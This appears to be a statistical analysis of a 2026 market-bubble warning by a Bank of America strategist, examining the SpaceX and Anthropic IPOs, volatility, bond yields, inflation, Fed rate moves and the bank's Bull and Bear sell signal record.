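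Ten cases would be too few even if each had a clear result. Suppose stock markets fall in three out of ten twelve-month periods, whether or not there has been a large IPO. There is then a 15% chance that five or more of ten IPOs would be followed by a fall through luck alone. A list in which half the IPOs preceded a decline would therefore be weak evidence of danger, and press reports of the bank's list name only two.

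The earlier IPOs were also much smaller than SpaceX's. The largest before 2026 was Saudi Aramco's, which raised about $29 billion in December 2019. World stocks fell by about a third within four months of that sale, but the COVID-19 pandemic caused the fall.

There is more evidence on waves of share sales than on single giant ones. Deutsche Bank's strategists found that stocks had usually done very well during past IPO waves. They concluded that strong markets cause the waves, and that the waves have little immediate effect on the market. Weaker returns eventually follow, but a wave can last a long time before they do.

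Kaul considers such waves a warning sign because company insiders know their businesses better than outsiders do and are keenest to sell when the price is high. He lists six bubbles with a rush of share sales, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the dotcom boom. His list has the same weakness as Hartnett's table of past peaks, since it leaves out rushes that did not end in a crash. Greenwood and colleagues provide better support for his view, because they chose their cases by a fixed rule and found that industries that crashed had issued more shares.

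Companies may also sell shares because they need the money. Hughes pointed out that technology companies used to pay for growth from their own cash flow but now need outside capital for AI. Alphabet, which was already listed, raised $85 billion in June, more than SpaceX did.

Robert Buckland, a former Citigroup strategist, pointed out that buybacks and takeovers had been removing shares from the market for years, whereas the crash of 2000 followed a long period of heavy share sales by technology companies. The new IPOs would enlarge the US market by about 6%, but in his view "the glut's just begun". If he is right, the comparison with 2000 suggests trouble after 2026.

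### SpaceX since June

SpaceX shares rose 19% to close at about $161 on 12 June, their first day of trading, according to Stocktwits' *SpaceX Closes Up 19%* (2026). The company joined the Russell indexes after the close on 26 June and the MSCI indexes on 29 June.

The day of the Russell entry is a good test of whether forced buying moves prices. *SpaceX rises modestly ahead of Russell rebalance, Nasdaq entry next* (Randewich, Reuters) reports that traders exchanged about $19 billion of SpaceX shares, almost half of it in the last few minutes. The price rose 0.15%. Investors knew in advance that the funds would have to buy, so some had probably bought earlier to sell to them.

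SpaceX entered the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July, but being in the index did not keep its share price up. *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO* (Brown, 2026) reports that the shares peaked above $225 but had fallen below the $135 IPO price by 5 August, a drop of more than 40% within eight weeks of the IPO.

A lock-up was due to end on 6 August, which would more than quadruple the number of shares that investors could trade. At a little under $135 each, the newly tradable shares would have been worth more than $200 billion, nearly three times what the IPO had raised. Their owners did not have to sell, so this is an upper limit on the extra supply.

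A larger float also increases a company's index weight. Nasdaq ignores future lock-up dates and updates its float figures at each quarterly review. If all the new shares counted as float in September, funds tracking the Nasdaq-100 would have had to buy roughly 8% of them, the same proportion as in July. Other investors would have had to buy most of what insiders sold.

SpaceX shares recovered somewhat in late November. They rose 6% in early trading on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Rise 6% as U.S. Trading Resumes After Thanksgiving* (2026). On 30 November they gained over 3% on news that SpaceX and Tesla were close to agreeing a merger, TMTPost's *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，Anthropic涨近16%* reported.

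A merger with Tesla, which is in the S&P 500, could bring SpaceX into the index early. If SpaceX bought Tesla with its own shares, S&P's committee would be allowed to admit SpaceX even if it failed the usual tests. If Tesla bought SpaceX, SpaceX would become part of a company already in the index. In either case, S&P 500 funds could end up owning SpaceX without the exemption that S&P refused in June.

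### Anthropic's record and OpenAI's delay

Anthropic began its share offering on 10 November, proposing to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later it settled on 980 million at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, passing SpaceX's record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That was about a third more than the original offer would have raised at the middle of its price range. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion, so investors bought a little over 5% of it.

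Existing shareholders supplied only 2.4% of the shares in the sale, and the company issued the rest. That doesn't fit well with the idea of insiders rushing to cash in, although staff could separately sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, as Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

On that day, 19 November, Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97, 17% above their IPO price, while the main US indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The Dow fell by about 1,100 points. Investors selling other shares to buy Anthropic probably did not cause the fall. They would most likely have sold other technology shares, and Dittman (2026), in *Dow Drops 1,100 Points as Anthropic Pops 17%*, noted that technology was not the main cause of the fall that day.

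Anthropic fell along with other AI stocks on 20 November. Venema (2026) reported in *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink* that the S&P 500 and the Dow had joined the Nasdaq in a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. Anthropic then gained 11% on 27 November and 15.86% on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). It closed at $106.45, its highest since the IPO and 28% above the issue price. The two gains imply a price of about $83 just before Thanksgiving, so the first-day profit had disappeared within a week.

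Nasdaq ranks a new company for fast entry to the Nasdaq-100 on its seventh trading day. Anthropic's was 30 November, which was also the reference date for the index's yearly review. Under Nasdaq's rules, a company that reaches its seventh trading day by the reference date joins the index when the review takes effect, on 21 December. If Anthropic had listed one day later, it would have had to wait until after Christmas.

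Nasdaq should count Anthropic at about $313 billion, which is three times the value of the 980 million shares at that day's close. The figure would be higher if the banks had bought extra shares by then. The whole company was worth about $1.9 trillion. Anthropic's weight will probably be close to SpaceX's in July. It can't join the S&P 500 until at least November 2027.

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO on 8 June, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. By then Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and OpenAI's losses were growing. OpenAI had still not sold shares to the public by early December.

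Hartnett wrote in May that no one would cut their holdings before the IPOs. If he meant all three, he was wrong, because US stocks were already at seven-month lows when Anthropic began trading, and OpenAI's IPO was perhaps a year away. He could be right only about SpaceX's IPO, which came three weeks after his note.

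## Falling volatility and rising bond yields

Hartnett wrote of "collapsing vol" in his first May note and "slumping vol" in his second, without naming an index. He almost certainly meant the S&P 500, whose volatility had dropped sharply that spring. The volatility of chip stocks had not fallen in the same way.

### How calm the market was in May

Options cost more when traders expect larger price swings, so option prices imply a forecast of volatility. *Flow Fragility* (Rubner, 2026), a commentary for the trading firm Citadel Securities, put the S&P 500's one-month implied volatility at about 26% a year at the end of March and about 15% in mid-May, or typical daily moves of 1.6% and 0.9%. The May level was low but not extreme. The VIX, the best-known measure of the index's implied volatility, has averaged nearly 20 since 1990 and fell below 10 in 2017.

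Xu (2026), in *Upside Chasing in Tech Stocks Surges to Covid Extremes*, reported that the VIX, which tracks expected volatility in the S&P 500, had fallen 4 points in a month while a matching index for single stocks had risen 1 point. The gap between them was near the top of its historical range. Technology stocks had gained 20% over the month, but four of the S&P 500's 11 sectors had fallen and three had barely moved.

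An index can become calmer without its members doing so if they stop moving together. For a large number of similar stocks, roughly:

index volatility = volatility of a typical stock × √(average correlation between stocks)

If each stock has a volatility of 40% and the average correlation is 0.42, the index has a volatility of 26%. If the correlation drops to 0.14, the index's volatility falls to 15%, although every stock swings as much as before. Index volatility can quickly rise again, because stocks tend to fall together in a panic.

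Rubner saw a pattern in chip stocks that traders call "spot up, vol up". Investors were paying more and more for options that would gain from further rises, which pushed implied volatility up along with share prices. Private investors were trading chip options at 2.8 times their average daily volume. Hartnett had listed "collapsing vol" directly after the SOX's 62% gap, but the phrase described the wider market better than the SOX.

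### How calm can build up risk

Some funds decide how much to invest by looking at recent volatility. They choose a target, such as 10% a year, and follow a simple rule:

share in stocks = target volatility / measured volatility

Rubner estimated that funds with a 10% volatility target had raised their stock allocation from about 53% in April to about 72% in May. The formula implies that measured volatility had fallen from about 19% to 14%. If volatility returned to 19%, the funds would have to sell about a quarter of their stocks. Their selling could push prices down further and raise volatility again, which would force them to sell more.

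Leveraged funds, which promise a multiple of an index's daily return, amplify market moves in both directions. Suppose a fund has $100 of investors' money and promises twice the index's return, so it holds $200 of stocks. If the index falls 10%, the fund has $80 left and $180 of stocks. It now needs only $160 of stocks, twice the $80, so it sells $20 worth. If the index rose 10% instead, the fund would buy $20 worth. Rubner put the assets of US leveraged funds at a record $203 billion, up 49% since the end of March, with about 70% of their stock holdings in technology.

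Options had also been holding volatility down. Trading firms that own options often protect themselves by selling shares when prices rise and buying when they fall, which dampens the swings. Options covering about $4 trillion of stocks and indexes expired in mid-May, and Rubner expected the market to lose some of that cushion. He still expected stocks to rise over the medium term. (He also recommended buying options as protection, a business in which his firm is one of the largest traders.)

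Borrowing builds up more slowly. After a long calm, investors and banks see few recent losses, so they borrow and lend more against the same assets. The economist Hyman Minsky argued that stability breeds instability in this way. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from history*, tested the idea with data from 60 countries going back up to 211 years. They found that the level of volatility by itself did not predict banking crises, but long periods of low volatility did, including in data they had not used to fit their model. They also found that credit and debt grew excessively during these periods.

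According to CXO Advisory's *Market Volatility as Crisis Predictor*, the study counted a country's volatility as low only when it was below that country's own slowly moving trend. The economists calculated one volatility figure a year, from the 12 monthly returns between July and June.

The calm of May 2026 hardly qualifies, because it had lasted about six weeks and the year to June 2026 also included the fall in March and the steep recovery. A banking crisis is also different from a fall in chip stocks. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, did examine stock market crises and found that both unusually low and unusually high volatility made them more likely, so an investor could take either as a warning.

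### Volatility in past bubbles

In July 2025, Bank of America's own options strategists drew the opposite conclusion from low volatility. Goldstein, in *Volatility suggests AI is not in a bubble*, reported that a team led by Benjamin Bowler had examined nine bubbles, from the Dow in 1929 to a popular technology fund in 2021, and found that volatility rose in all nine as the bubble grew. The S&P 500's measured volatility had just fallen to 8.5%, so the team thought a bubble in AI stocks was possible but not about to burst. They expected volatility to rise more strongly along with prices in the bubble's final stages.

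Bowler's evidence has the same selection bias as Hartnett's table of peaks, and the late 1990s also had calm periods, as his team acknowledged. But it makes sense that volatility would rise late in a bubble, because buyers then disagree more about what shares are worth and many have borrowed. If volatility rose in all nine bubbles, it is hard to see why falling volatility should be on a list of bubble symptoms. Hartnett may have meant that calm markets encourage the buying that comes before a bubble's last stage.

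The SOX fit Bowler's pattern much better than Hartnett's. By Xtollo's measure, its volatility nearly tripled from early May to almost 95% on 18 June, a level comparable with the dotcom years, while prices were still high. The level alone was less remarkable, because the SOX had gained almost 19% in a single day in April 2025, which is enough to push a ten-day measure to about 95% even if the other nine days are flat. That burst of volatility came near a low and preceded the following year's rise.

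### How rising yields could end a boom

In Hartnett's argument, a boom makes households richer and companies busier, so spending and prices rise. Inflation erodes the value of a bond's fixed payments, so investors demand a higher yield. The central bank then raises its short-term interest rate to slow spending. Higher yields make future profits worth less today and make borrowing more expensive, which affects AI companies that borrow to build data centers.

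In May 2026 he thought the middle steps were out of order. Hartnett and colleagues wrote in the first note that few people expected Warsh to raise rates that year, which they believed was why investors were buying stocks and commodities and why bond yields were rising. Tickmill's *BofA 'The Flow Show' 15/5/26* (2026), a broker's summary, stated the implication that the bond market would have to tighten financial conditions if the Federal Reserve would not. The second note referred to "bond vigilantes", investors who sell government bonds in protest at inflation or loose policy.

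The effect on share prices comes from discounting, which converts a future profit into its value today:

value today = profit / (1 + r)ⁿ

Here n is the number of years until the profit arrives, and r is the yearly return investors require, which is the yield on safe bonds plus an extra return for risk. Suppose bond yields rise by one percentage point and lift r from 7% to 8%.

| When $100 of profit arrives | Value today at 7% | Value today at 8% | Loss |
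|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | $93.46 | $92.59 | 0.9% |
| In 10 years | $50.83 | $46.32 | 8.9% |
| In 20 years | $25.84 | $21.45 | 17.0% |

Shares in fast-growing companies lose the most when bond yields rise, because buyers pay largely for profits many years away. A company that already earns a lot is less exposed than a dotcom company that had no profits.

The example assumes that the profit stays at $100, which may not hold. If yields rise because the economy is growing faster, expected profits may rise too and offset some or all of the loss. If yields rise because of inflation, companies also charge higher prices, which may raise their profits. The clearer threat to shares is a rise in the real yield, the yield after expected inflation.

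In May the 30-year yield touched 5.19%, its highest since July 2007, and the 10-year yield reached 4.69%. Yardeni QuickTakes' *Don't Freak Out About The Bond Vigilantes Just Yet* called such yields normal and attributed the jump partly to strong economic data and partly to high wholesale inflation. Its founder, Ed Yardeni, coined the term "bond vigilantes" in the 1980s.

Even if Hartnett is right about how bubbles end, rising yields are little help in predicting when they will end. The ten-year yield rose from about 4.7% to 6.4% during 1999, yet the Nasdaq Composite gained 86% that year. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in June 1999, nine months before the Nasdaq peaked. In the first note, Hartnett and colleagues compared the joint rise of the Nasdaq and bond yields in 2026 with both 1999 and 2009. Stocks crashed soon after 1999, whereas a decade of gains followed 2009.

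### What happened when inflation passed 4%

Hartnett based his warning about inflation on 11 cases that Jackson reported. In those cases, the S&P 500 lost an average of 3.5% in the three months after inflation first passed 4%, and 6.6% in the six months after. The index normally gains about 2% in three months and 4% in six.

Six-month returns typically vary by about 12 percentage points, so an average of 11 cases has a margin of error of around 7 points either way. The six-month loss is about 11 points worse than normal, which would be unlikely to happen by chance if the bank had set the 4% threshold before looking at the results. The three-month loss is less convincing because one case probably accounts for most of it.

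That case is 1987. Inflation rose from 3.9% in July to 4.3% in August, the month the Dow peaked. Between the end of August and the end of November, the S&P 500 fell 30%. If that is the bank's figure for 1987, the other ten cases lost an average of only 0.8% over three months:

(11 × −3.5% + 30%) / 10 = −0.85%

The six-month average depends less on the August 1987 case. The S&P 500 was down 19% six months after that date, and without that case the average loss would be 5.4%.

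The cases also have little in common apart from inflation passing 4%. It passed that level in mid-1941 as the United States armed for war, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor within the following six months. It passed 4% again in 1946, when the government was lifting wartime price controls. It passed 4% in March 1973, a few months before an oil embargo, and stocks fell for more than a year. When it passed 4% in April 2021, the economy was reopening after the pandemic, interest rates were near zero, and the S&P 500 gained 5% in three months and 10% in six.

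The 2021 case suggests that the central bank's response may matter more than the threshold. The relationship between yields and stocks has also changed. Schwab Asset Management's *Great Moderation Era* contrasts an earlier, more inflationary era, when rising yields mostly reflected inflation, with the calmer period that followed. It finds that the correlation between yields and the S&P 500 has recently been close to zero. An average across these periods may not describe any of them well.

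The twelfth case began in May 2026, when US inflation rose to 4.2% from 3.8% in April, according to RTTNews. The S&P 500 ended that month at a record 7,580, according to Oninvest. The main US indexes were at seven-month lows on 19 November, so the S&P 500 had fallen below its end-of-May level by then. The decline was in the same direction as the average, but one more case does not change the statistic much.

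### Inflation after May

Inflation was 4.2% in the 12 months through May, the highest 12-month rate since April 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported. Hartnett's prediction that inflation would reach 4–5% "in coming months" came true within three weeks of his second note.

Inflation then eased for a while. The Bureau of Labor Statistics price index implies a rate of about 3.4% for July and August, and the bureau gives 3.7% for September. Prices rose 0.6% in September alone and 0.4% in October, when analysts had expected 0.3%.

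There is no official annual inflation rate for October 2026 because the government shutdown a year earlier prevented the bureau from collecting prices for comparison, according to Cameron (2026) in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*. *Inflation Rate Flirts With 4% as Prices Keep Climbing* (Rainey, 2026) put analysts' estimates at about 4%. Hartnett's figure of over 5% by the midterm elections was too high because it was based on prices rising 0.4% a month, and they rose more slowly than that over the summer.

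The causes only partly match his account. Irwin (2026), in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*, attributed the year's renewed inflation to a surge in energy prices caused by the war with Iran. An oil shock could have pushed up inflation and bond yields without any boom in AI stocks. The AI boom did contribute by making chips scarce. Hartnett and colleagues noted in May that South Korean export prices for DRAM, a common type of memory chip, had risen 223% in a year. Inflation had also been above the Federal Reserve's 2% target for nearly six years, well before the spring rally began.

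### The Federal Reserve's decisions

The Federal Reserve waited until September to raise rates. Its policy committee left its target range unchanged at its meetings in June (Federal Reserve, 2026) and July (Federal Reserve, 2026).

| Meeting in 2026 | Target range after the meeting | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | 3.5–3.75%, unchanged | 12–0 |
| 29 July | 3.5–3.75%, unchanged | 9–3 |
| 16 September | 3.75–4%, raised | Unanimous |
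| 28 October | 3.75–4%, unchanged | Two members wanted a rise |

The September increase was the first since 2023. Warsh said the summer's figures did not show that underlying inflation had "meaningfully improved". Hartnett thought few investors expected any increase that year, but he had written that tightening would come after inflation reached 4–5%, and it did. This prediction was the most accurate part of his account, although the quarter-point increase only reversed a cut made in December 2025.

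The committee paused its rate increases in October. Gioino (2026) reported in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* that Warsh thought the "monetary medicine" was beginning to work. Irwin (2026) reported in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* that traders still saw an 86% chance of another increase in December. After the October inflation figures, Bank of America economists wrote that the Federal Reserve seemed to be "falling behind the curve", Rainey reported.

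许 reports in *精准预测大跌的美银Hartnett：“卖出信号”已经结束* that in mid-October Hartnett named two conditions for returning to riskier investments, one of which was a rate rise on 28 October to restore the Federal Reserve's credibility. This looks like a reversal, since in May he had described tightening as part of how bubbles end. The change makes sense if a higher short-term rate leads investors to expect less inflation, because long-term yields can then fall. Irwin made a similar point about the September increase. But by this reasoning Hartnett could treat either a rise or a refusal to raise rates as bad for stocks, depending on how bond investors reacted.

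### Bond yields up to December

In his first May note, Hartnett projected yields for mid-August based on how they had moved after previous Federal Reserve chairs took over. They had typically risen by about half a percentage point in three months, which would put the two-year yield at 4.53% and the ten-year yield at 4.93%. In early November, both were still slightly below those levels, at 4.46% and 4.84%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.46% After Jobs Data* (2026). They then climbed again. The ten-year yield was 4.92% on 27 November, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026), and 5.07% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026).

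Hartnett was right that bond yields had risen, but the increase was moderate. His projection implies a ten-year yield of about 4.4% in mid-May, a rise of roughly 0.6 percentage points. If the required return in the example above rose from 7% to 7.6%, a profit due in 20 years would lose about 11% of its present value, and one due next year would lose about 0.6%. That is enough to hurt expensive growth stocks, but too little to explain a collapse on the scale of 2000.

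Hartnett had also begun to watch the real yield on ten-year bonds. In October it was close to 3%, a level he associated with the dotcom crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Yicai (2026) put the yield at 2.93% on 3 December.

The historical evidence for this threshold is weak. The real yield, as usually measured from inflation-protected government bonds, was above 3% for most of the dotcom boom as well as at its end. It reached 3% in 2008 only after Lehman Brothers failed, and it was below 2% when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

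By late October Hartnett blamed bond yields for holding AI stocks back. 卜 reported in *美银Hartnett：AI与ABB的矛盾正在引爆* that Hartnett had counted 42 rate increases by central banks worldwide in six months. He thought governments would step in before yields rose out of control, perhaps by having central banks buy bonds. He expected real relief for AI stocks in the first half of 2027, if peace brought down oil prices and central banks stopped raising rates.

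In early December there was little sign of that relief. Traders fully expected a quarter-point Fed rate increase on 9 December, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). On 4 December the government reported that US employment had fallen by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of 92,000. RYT9 (2026) reported that yields slipped, but the ten-year yield was still 5.04% and analysts still expected the increase.

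## The sell signal and the 2–3% fall

Bank of America's Bull and Bear Indicator scores investors' optimism from 0 to 10. The bank's rules are to sell above 8 and buy below 2, according to BofA Securities' *Bull Risks*, the Flow Show of 15 January 2026. A signal normally lasts one to three months. The one that began on 22 May lasted almost five, and US stocks set several records before it ended.

Both rules go against the crowd. Very optimistic investors have usually bought already, so they have little cash left to push prices higher, and bad news can make many of them sell at once. Very pessimistic investors have mostly sold, so even slightly better news can bring them back. *The leading indicator that's flashing ‘buy’ for the first time since January* (Langston, 2019) reports that the indicator gave a buy signal in September 2019, when it fell from 2.4 to 1.3. The S&P 500 rose about 6% over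 the next three months.

The reasoning works better for buying than for selling. Frightened or indebted investors sell quickly, so a panic tends to end soon. Optimists can keep buying for a long time because savings, dividends and share buybacks keep supplying them with money.

### What goes into the indicator

The indicator has six components:

| Component | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Hedge funds' positions | Larger bets on rising prices, less protection against a fall |
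| Other fund managers' positions | More stocks and less cash in the Fund Manager Survey |
| Flows into stock funds | More money coming in |
| Flows into bond funds | More money going into risky company bonds and the debt of emerging markets |
| Credit markets | A smaller extra yield on risky bonds |
| Breadth of stock markets | More national stock indexes above their 50-day and 200-day averages |

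The bank ranks the indicator's components against their own past. In early August, when the indicator stood at 9.7, these included fund managers' stock positions at the 99th percentile, flows into stock funds at the 97th and hedge funds' positions at the 80th, according to Wallstreetcn's *BofA Bull & Bear Indicator Hits Highest Level Since 2021!* (2026).

A score of 9.7 can't be a plain average of six such rankings. An average of 97 requires a total of 582 points, and these three supply 276. The other three would have to supply 306, but their maximum is 300. The bank must therefore give some components more weight or rescale the result, so a rise from 7 to 8 may not represent the same change in optimism as a rise from 8 to 9.

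Outsiders can't easily check the indicator, because the bank doesn't publish the data. For *Testing a Proxy for the Bank of America Bull & Bear Indicator*, LeCompte had Anthropic's Claude estimate monthly values from a picture of the chart. The typical error was 0.2 to 0.3 points, and turning points could be off by two to four weeks. These estimates can separate optimistic years from gloomy ones, but they can't reliably distinguish 7.8 from 8.0, the difference at issue on 22 May.

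Some of the components also rise just because prices have risen. Breadth is the clearest case, since it uses only prices. A high score therefore partly reflects a recent rally, and the research on moving averages found that rallies continued over the following months more often than they reversed.

### The old and new versions

The bank revised the indicator in 2025 and kept publishing the old version beside the new one. *B&B Bear, CPI Bull* (Hartnett, Galou and colleagues, 2025) announced a sell signal on 18 December, when the new version was at 8.5 and the old one at only 6.6.

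| Date | New version | Old version | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | 8.5 | 6.6 | Hartnett and colleagues |
| 15 January 2026 | 9.3 | 7.5 | BofA Securities |
| Early October 2026 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 许 |
| Mid-October 2026 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 许 |

The old version was roughly two points lower each time, and it gave no signal in December or mid-January. 许 puts its recent high at 8.0, on 1 September. If it had not been higher earlier in the summer, a client who relied on it got no warning in May, and it reached the threshold more than three months later.

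The two versions may also explain a contradiction about how unusual the readings were. In January the bank called 9.3 the highest since February 2018, so no reading in between had been above 9.3. But reports in July and August called 9.6 and 9.7 the highest since 2021, which implies that a reading in 2021 was at least that high. The bank may have recalculated the history in the meantime. Alternatively, the old version's January reading was its highest since February 2021, so someone may have mixed up the two versions.

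### How it reached 8 in May

The previous week's Flow Show put the indicator at 7.6, but the 22 May note gave its starting point as 7.8. The bank had apparently updated the figure in between, perhaps when the survey results came in.

Technology funds took in $9.0 billion that week, their largest inflow since October 2025, and emerging-market debt funds took in $2.2 billion, according to Newsquawk's *BofA weekly flow data shows USD 2.4bln into stocks*. The survey's record jump in stock holdings and drop in cash also contributed to the sell signal.

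Investors were much less keen on other stocks. They took $7.9 billion out of emerging-market stock funds, $4.4 billion out of Japanese funds and $2.3 billion out of European funds. Overall, stock funds took in a net $2.4 billion only. The signal is a warning about stocks worldwide, but much of the optimism behind it was about the United States, particularly technology.

The indicator also barely triggered the sell signal. The bank's rule requires a reading above 8.0, and the published figure was exactly 8.0, so the signal may have depended on rounding. This made little practical difference, since the indicator rose to 8.5 a week later.

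许 dates the start to 26 May instead of 22 May. Monday 25 May was a public holiday in the United States, so the 26th was the first trading day after the announcement. The bank may measure returns from that day.

### The survey and its separate signal

The May survey covered 170 managers overseeing close to half a trillion dollars, according to investingLive (2026). It found the largest overweight in commodities on record and the deepest underweight in bonds since June 2022. Only 16% expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in the next 12 months, but it raised them in September. This supports the contrarian view somewhat, since the majority was wrong about something that mattered a great deal to stock prices.

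The 73% of managers who named chip stocks the most crowded trade were giving their view of the market, and may own no chip stocks themselves. Their answers also don't show when a crowded trade will fail. The seven largest US technology companies topped the same list for about two years up to the spring of 2025, and their shares rose strongly in that time.

The survey's cash signal is to sell when cash levels are at 4% or less and to buy when they are at 5% or more. The fall to 3.9% in May triggered the sell signal, but the separate Bull and Bear Indicator had not yet triggered its own. investingLive conflated the two, reporting both that the fall had triggered a sell signal and that markets were still close to a formal one.

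The two signals of that week were not independent warnings, because the survey feeds into the indicator. Low cash triggered the first and then helped to trigger the second. (Edwards described the indicator as derived from the survey, which goes too far the other way, since the survey supplies only one component of six.)

The 3.9% cash level was also not extreme by recent standards. The managers had held a record low of 3.3% in December 2025. In July 2026 they held 3.6%, which 金融界's *美银：牛熊指标创2021年以来新高！* (2026) called a historic low, although it was above December's figure.

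### What the record says

Press reports give the indicator's record in several forms.

| When | Earlier sell signals | Average change in global stocks | Followed by a fall | Largest fall along the way | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16 | −2.4% | 63% | 6.4% | Hartnett and colleagues |
| December 2025 | 16 | −2.4% | 63% | 8.5% | Edwards |
| June 2026 | 17 | −2% to −3% | About 60% | Not given | Newsquawk |
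| July 2026 | 17 | −2% to −3% | Not given | 15–20% | 金融界 |

The June figures come from Newsquawk's *BofA weekly flow data shows USD 39bln into bonds*. Global stocks here means the MSCI ACWI index.

The figures in the last column probably measure different things, which would explain why they look inconsistent. Edwards describes 8.5% as an average reached by three months after the signal, and 6.4% may be the same average over a shorter period. The 15–20% range makes sense only as the worst cases, but a client could easily read it as the usual loss because 金融界 printed it directly after the average.

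The average of 2–3% hides two very different outcomes. Suppose stocks fell after ten of the 17 signals and rose by 4% on average after the other seven. For the overall average to be −2.5%, the ten falls must have averaged about 7%:

(17 × −2.5% − 7 × 4%) / 10 = −7.05%

Most of the 17 cases may have been far from the average fall of 2–3%. If so, an investor who sold would usually have either avoided a much larger loss or missed a gain.

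Langer (2026), in *Finanshus*, quotes a March note from Bank of America that refers to the end of earlier sell signals on 32 occasions since 2002. Wallstreetcn's *BofA's Hartnett* (2026) interprets this as 32 sell signals. Every signal that ended must first have been triggered, so the counts of 17 and 32 must follow different rules. The bank may have counted every drop below 8 for one figure and grouped crossings that were close together into a single signal for the other. If so, the grouping rule also affects the hit rate.

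### Whether the record beats chance

Sixty percent of 17 is about ten falls. Stocks also fall without any signal, and for global stocks this happens in roughly a third of all three-month periods. Seventeen dates chosen at random would therefore include five or six falls on average. The chance of getting ten or more by luck depends on the exact share:

| How often global stocks fall in three months | Falls expected in 17 periods | Chance of ten or more |
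|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.1 | 1.3% |
| 33% | 5.7 | 2.7% |
| 40% | 6.8 | 9% |

The average return leads to a similar conclusion. Global stocks normally gain about 2% in three months, so an average loss of 2.4% is more than four points worse than usual. Three-month returns typically vary by about 8 points, so an average of 17 cases has a margin of error of around 4 points either way. On the face of it, the indicator has done a little better than luck would explain.

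But 17 cases give only a rough idea of how much better the signal is than no signal. Ten falls in 17 is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere between about 36% and 78%, and the lower end is hardly different from having no signal. The calculation also assumes the signals were independent, but several may have come from the same boom. If the 17 signals represent ten separate episodes, six of which ended in a fall, the chance of doing at least that well by luck is nearly 8%.

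Hindsight is a bigger problem. The bank revised the indicator in 2025, so it must have calculated most of the new version's history when it already knew how stocks had performed. Someone who tried 20 unrelated, useless indicators would have a better than 40% chance of finding at least one with a record this good. Versions of a single indicator resemble one another, which makes a lucky find less likely, but only the bank knows how many it tried. In the bank's favor, at least the buy threshold predates the revision, since it was already 2 in 2019.

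In December, Hartnett and colleagues put the largest fall along the way at 6.4%, which is only slightly worse than would be expected in an ordinary market. A market that gains 2% in an average quarter, with a normal annual volatility of 16%, will on average dip about 5% below its starting level at some point within three months. An average of 8.5% would be a clearer sign of trouble.

The bank's own figures count against the indicator, because stocks have done better after its most extreme readings, when they should have done worse. BofA Securities reported in the January note that when the indicator had been above 9.3, global stocks had been flat on average over the next three months and the S&P 500 had lost 1%. Both results are better than the 2.4% loss after a first rise above 8. Readings above 9.3 are rare and probably come from a handful of episodes, so these figures don't refute the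 indicator, but they give no reason to worry more as the score climbs from 8 towards 10.

### The signal from December to March

The two signals since the revision are a fairer test, because the bank could not have fitted the new version to what happened afterwards.

The indicator jumped in December 2025 partly because exchange-traded stock funds took in a record $145 billion in a week. Hartnett and colleagues noted that $59 billion of this went into two S&P 500 funds and was probably related to the index's regular rebalancing. Investors also withdrew a record $46 billion from actively managed stock funds that week. Some of the apparent optimism was therefore probably routine trading by large institutions.

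The indicator rose further to 9.4 at the end of January, according to *BofA’s Hartnett says markets at extreme optimism, new sell signal issued* (2026). It dropped from 8.4 to 7.4 in late March, which ended the signal. By then the S&P 500 had fallen 5% since 17 December, and 7% from its highest point to its lowest, according to the note that Langer quotes.

The bank may have counted that as a failure, although it looks like a success. Ten falls in 16 signals is 62.5%, which matches the 63% figure from December. Adding the December signal gives ten in 17, or 59%, if the bank counted it as a failure, and 11 in 17, or 65%, if it counted it as a success. The bank's "around 60%" is closer to 59%. Timing could explain this, since global stocks had gained 3.9% by mid-January and US stocks did not reach their low until 30 March, nearly two weeks after the three months ended.

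The end of the sell signal didn't help investors decide when to buy either. Hartnett said it was too early, but the S&P 500's spring rally began within days. He reasoned that optimists had not yet given up and there had been no panic over the economy. According to the bank's figures, stocks had returned only 1% on average in the three months after earlier signals ended. His first buy signal would have come from a separate breadth rule, which requires a net 88% of national stock indexes to be below both their 50-day and 200-day averages. The figure that week was 39%.

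### From May to October

The indicator kept rising after 22 May. Newsquawk's *BofA weekly flow data shows USD 23.6bln into bonds* attributed the move to 8.5 to money flowing into risky bonds and gains spreading across more national markets. The indicator was at 8.7 on 5 June and later reached 9.2, before dipping to 9.1 in late June. Newsquawk's *BofA's weekly flow report notes USD 25.5bln out of cash* linked the dip to withdrawals from stock funds and weaker credit markets. The indicator reached 9.7 on 7 August.

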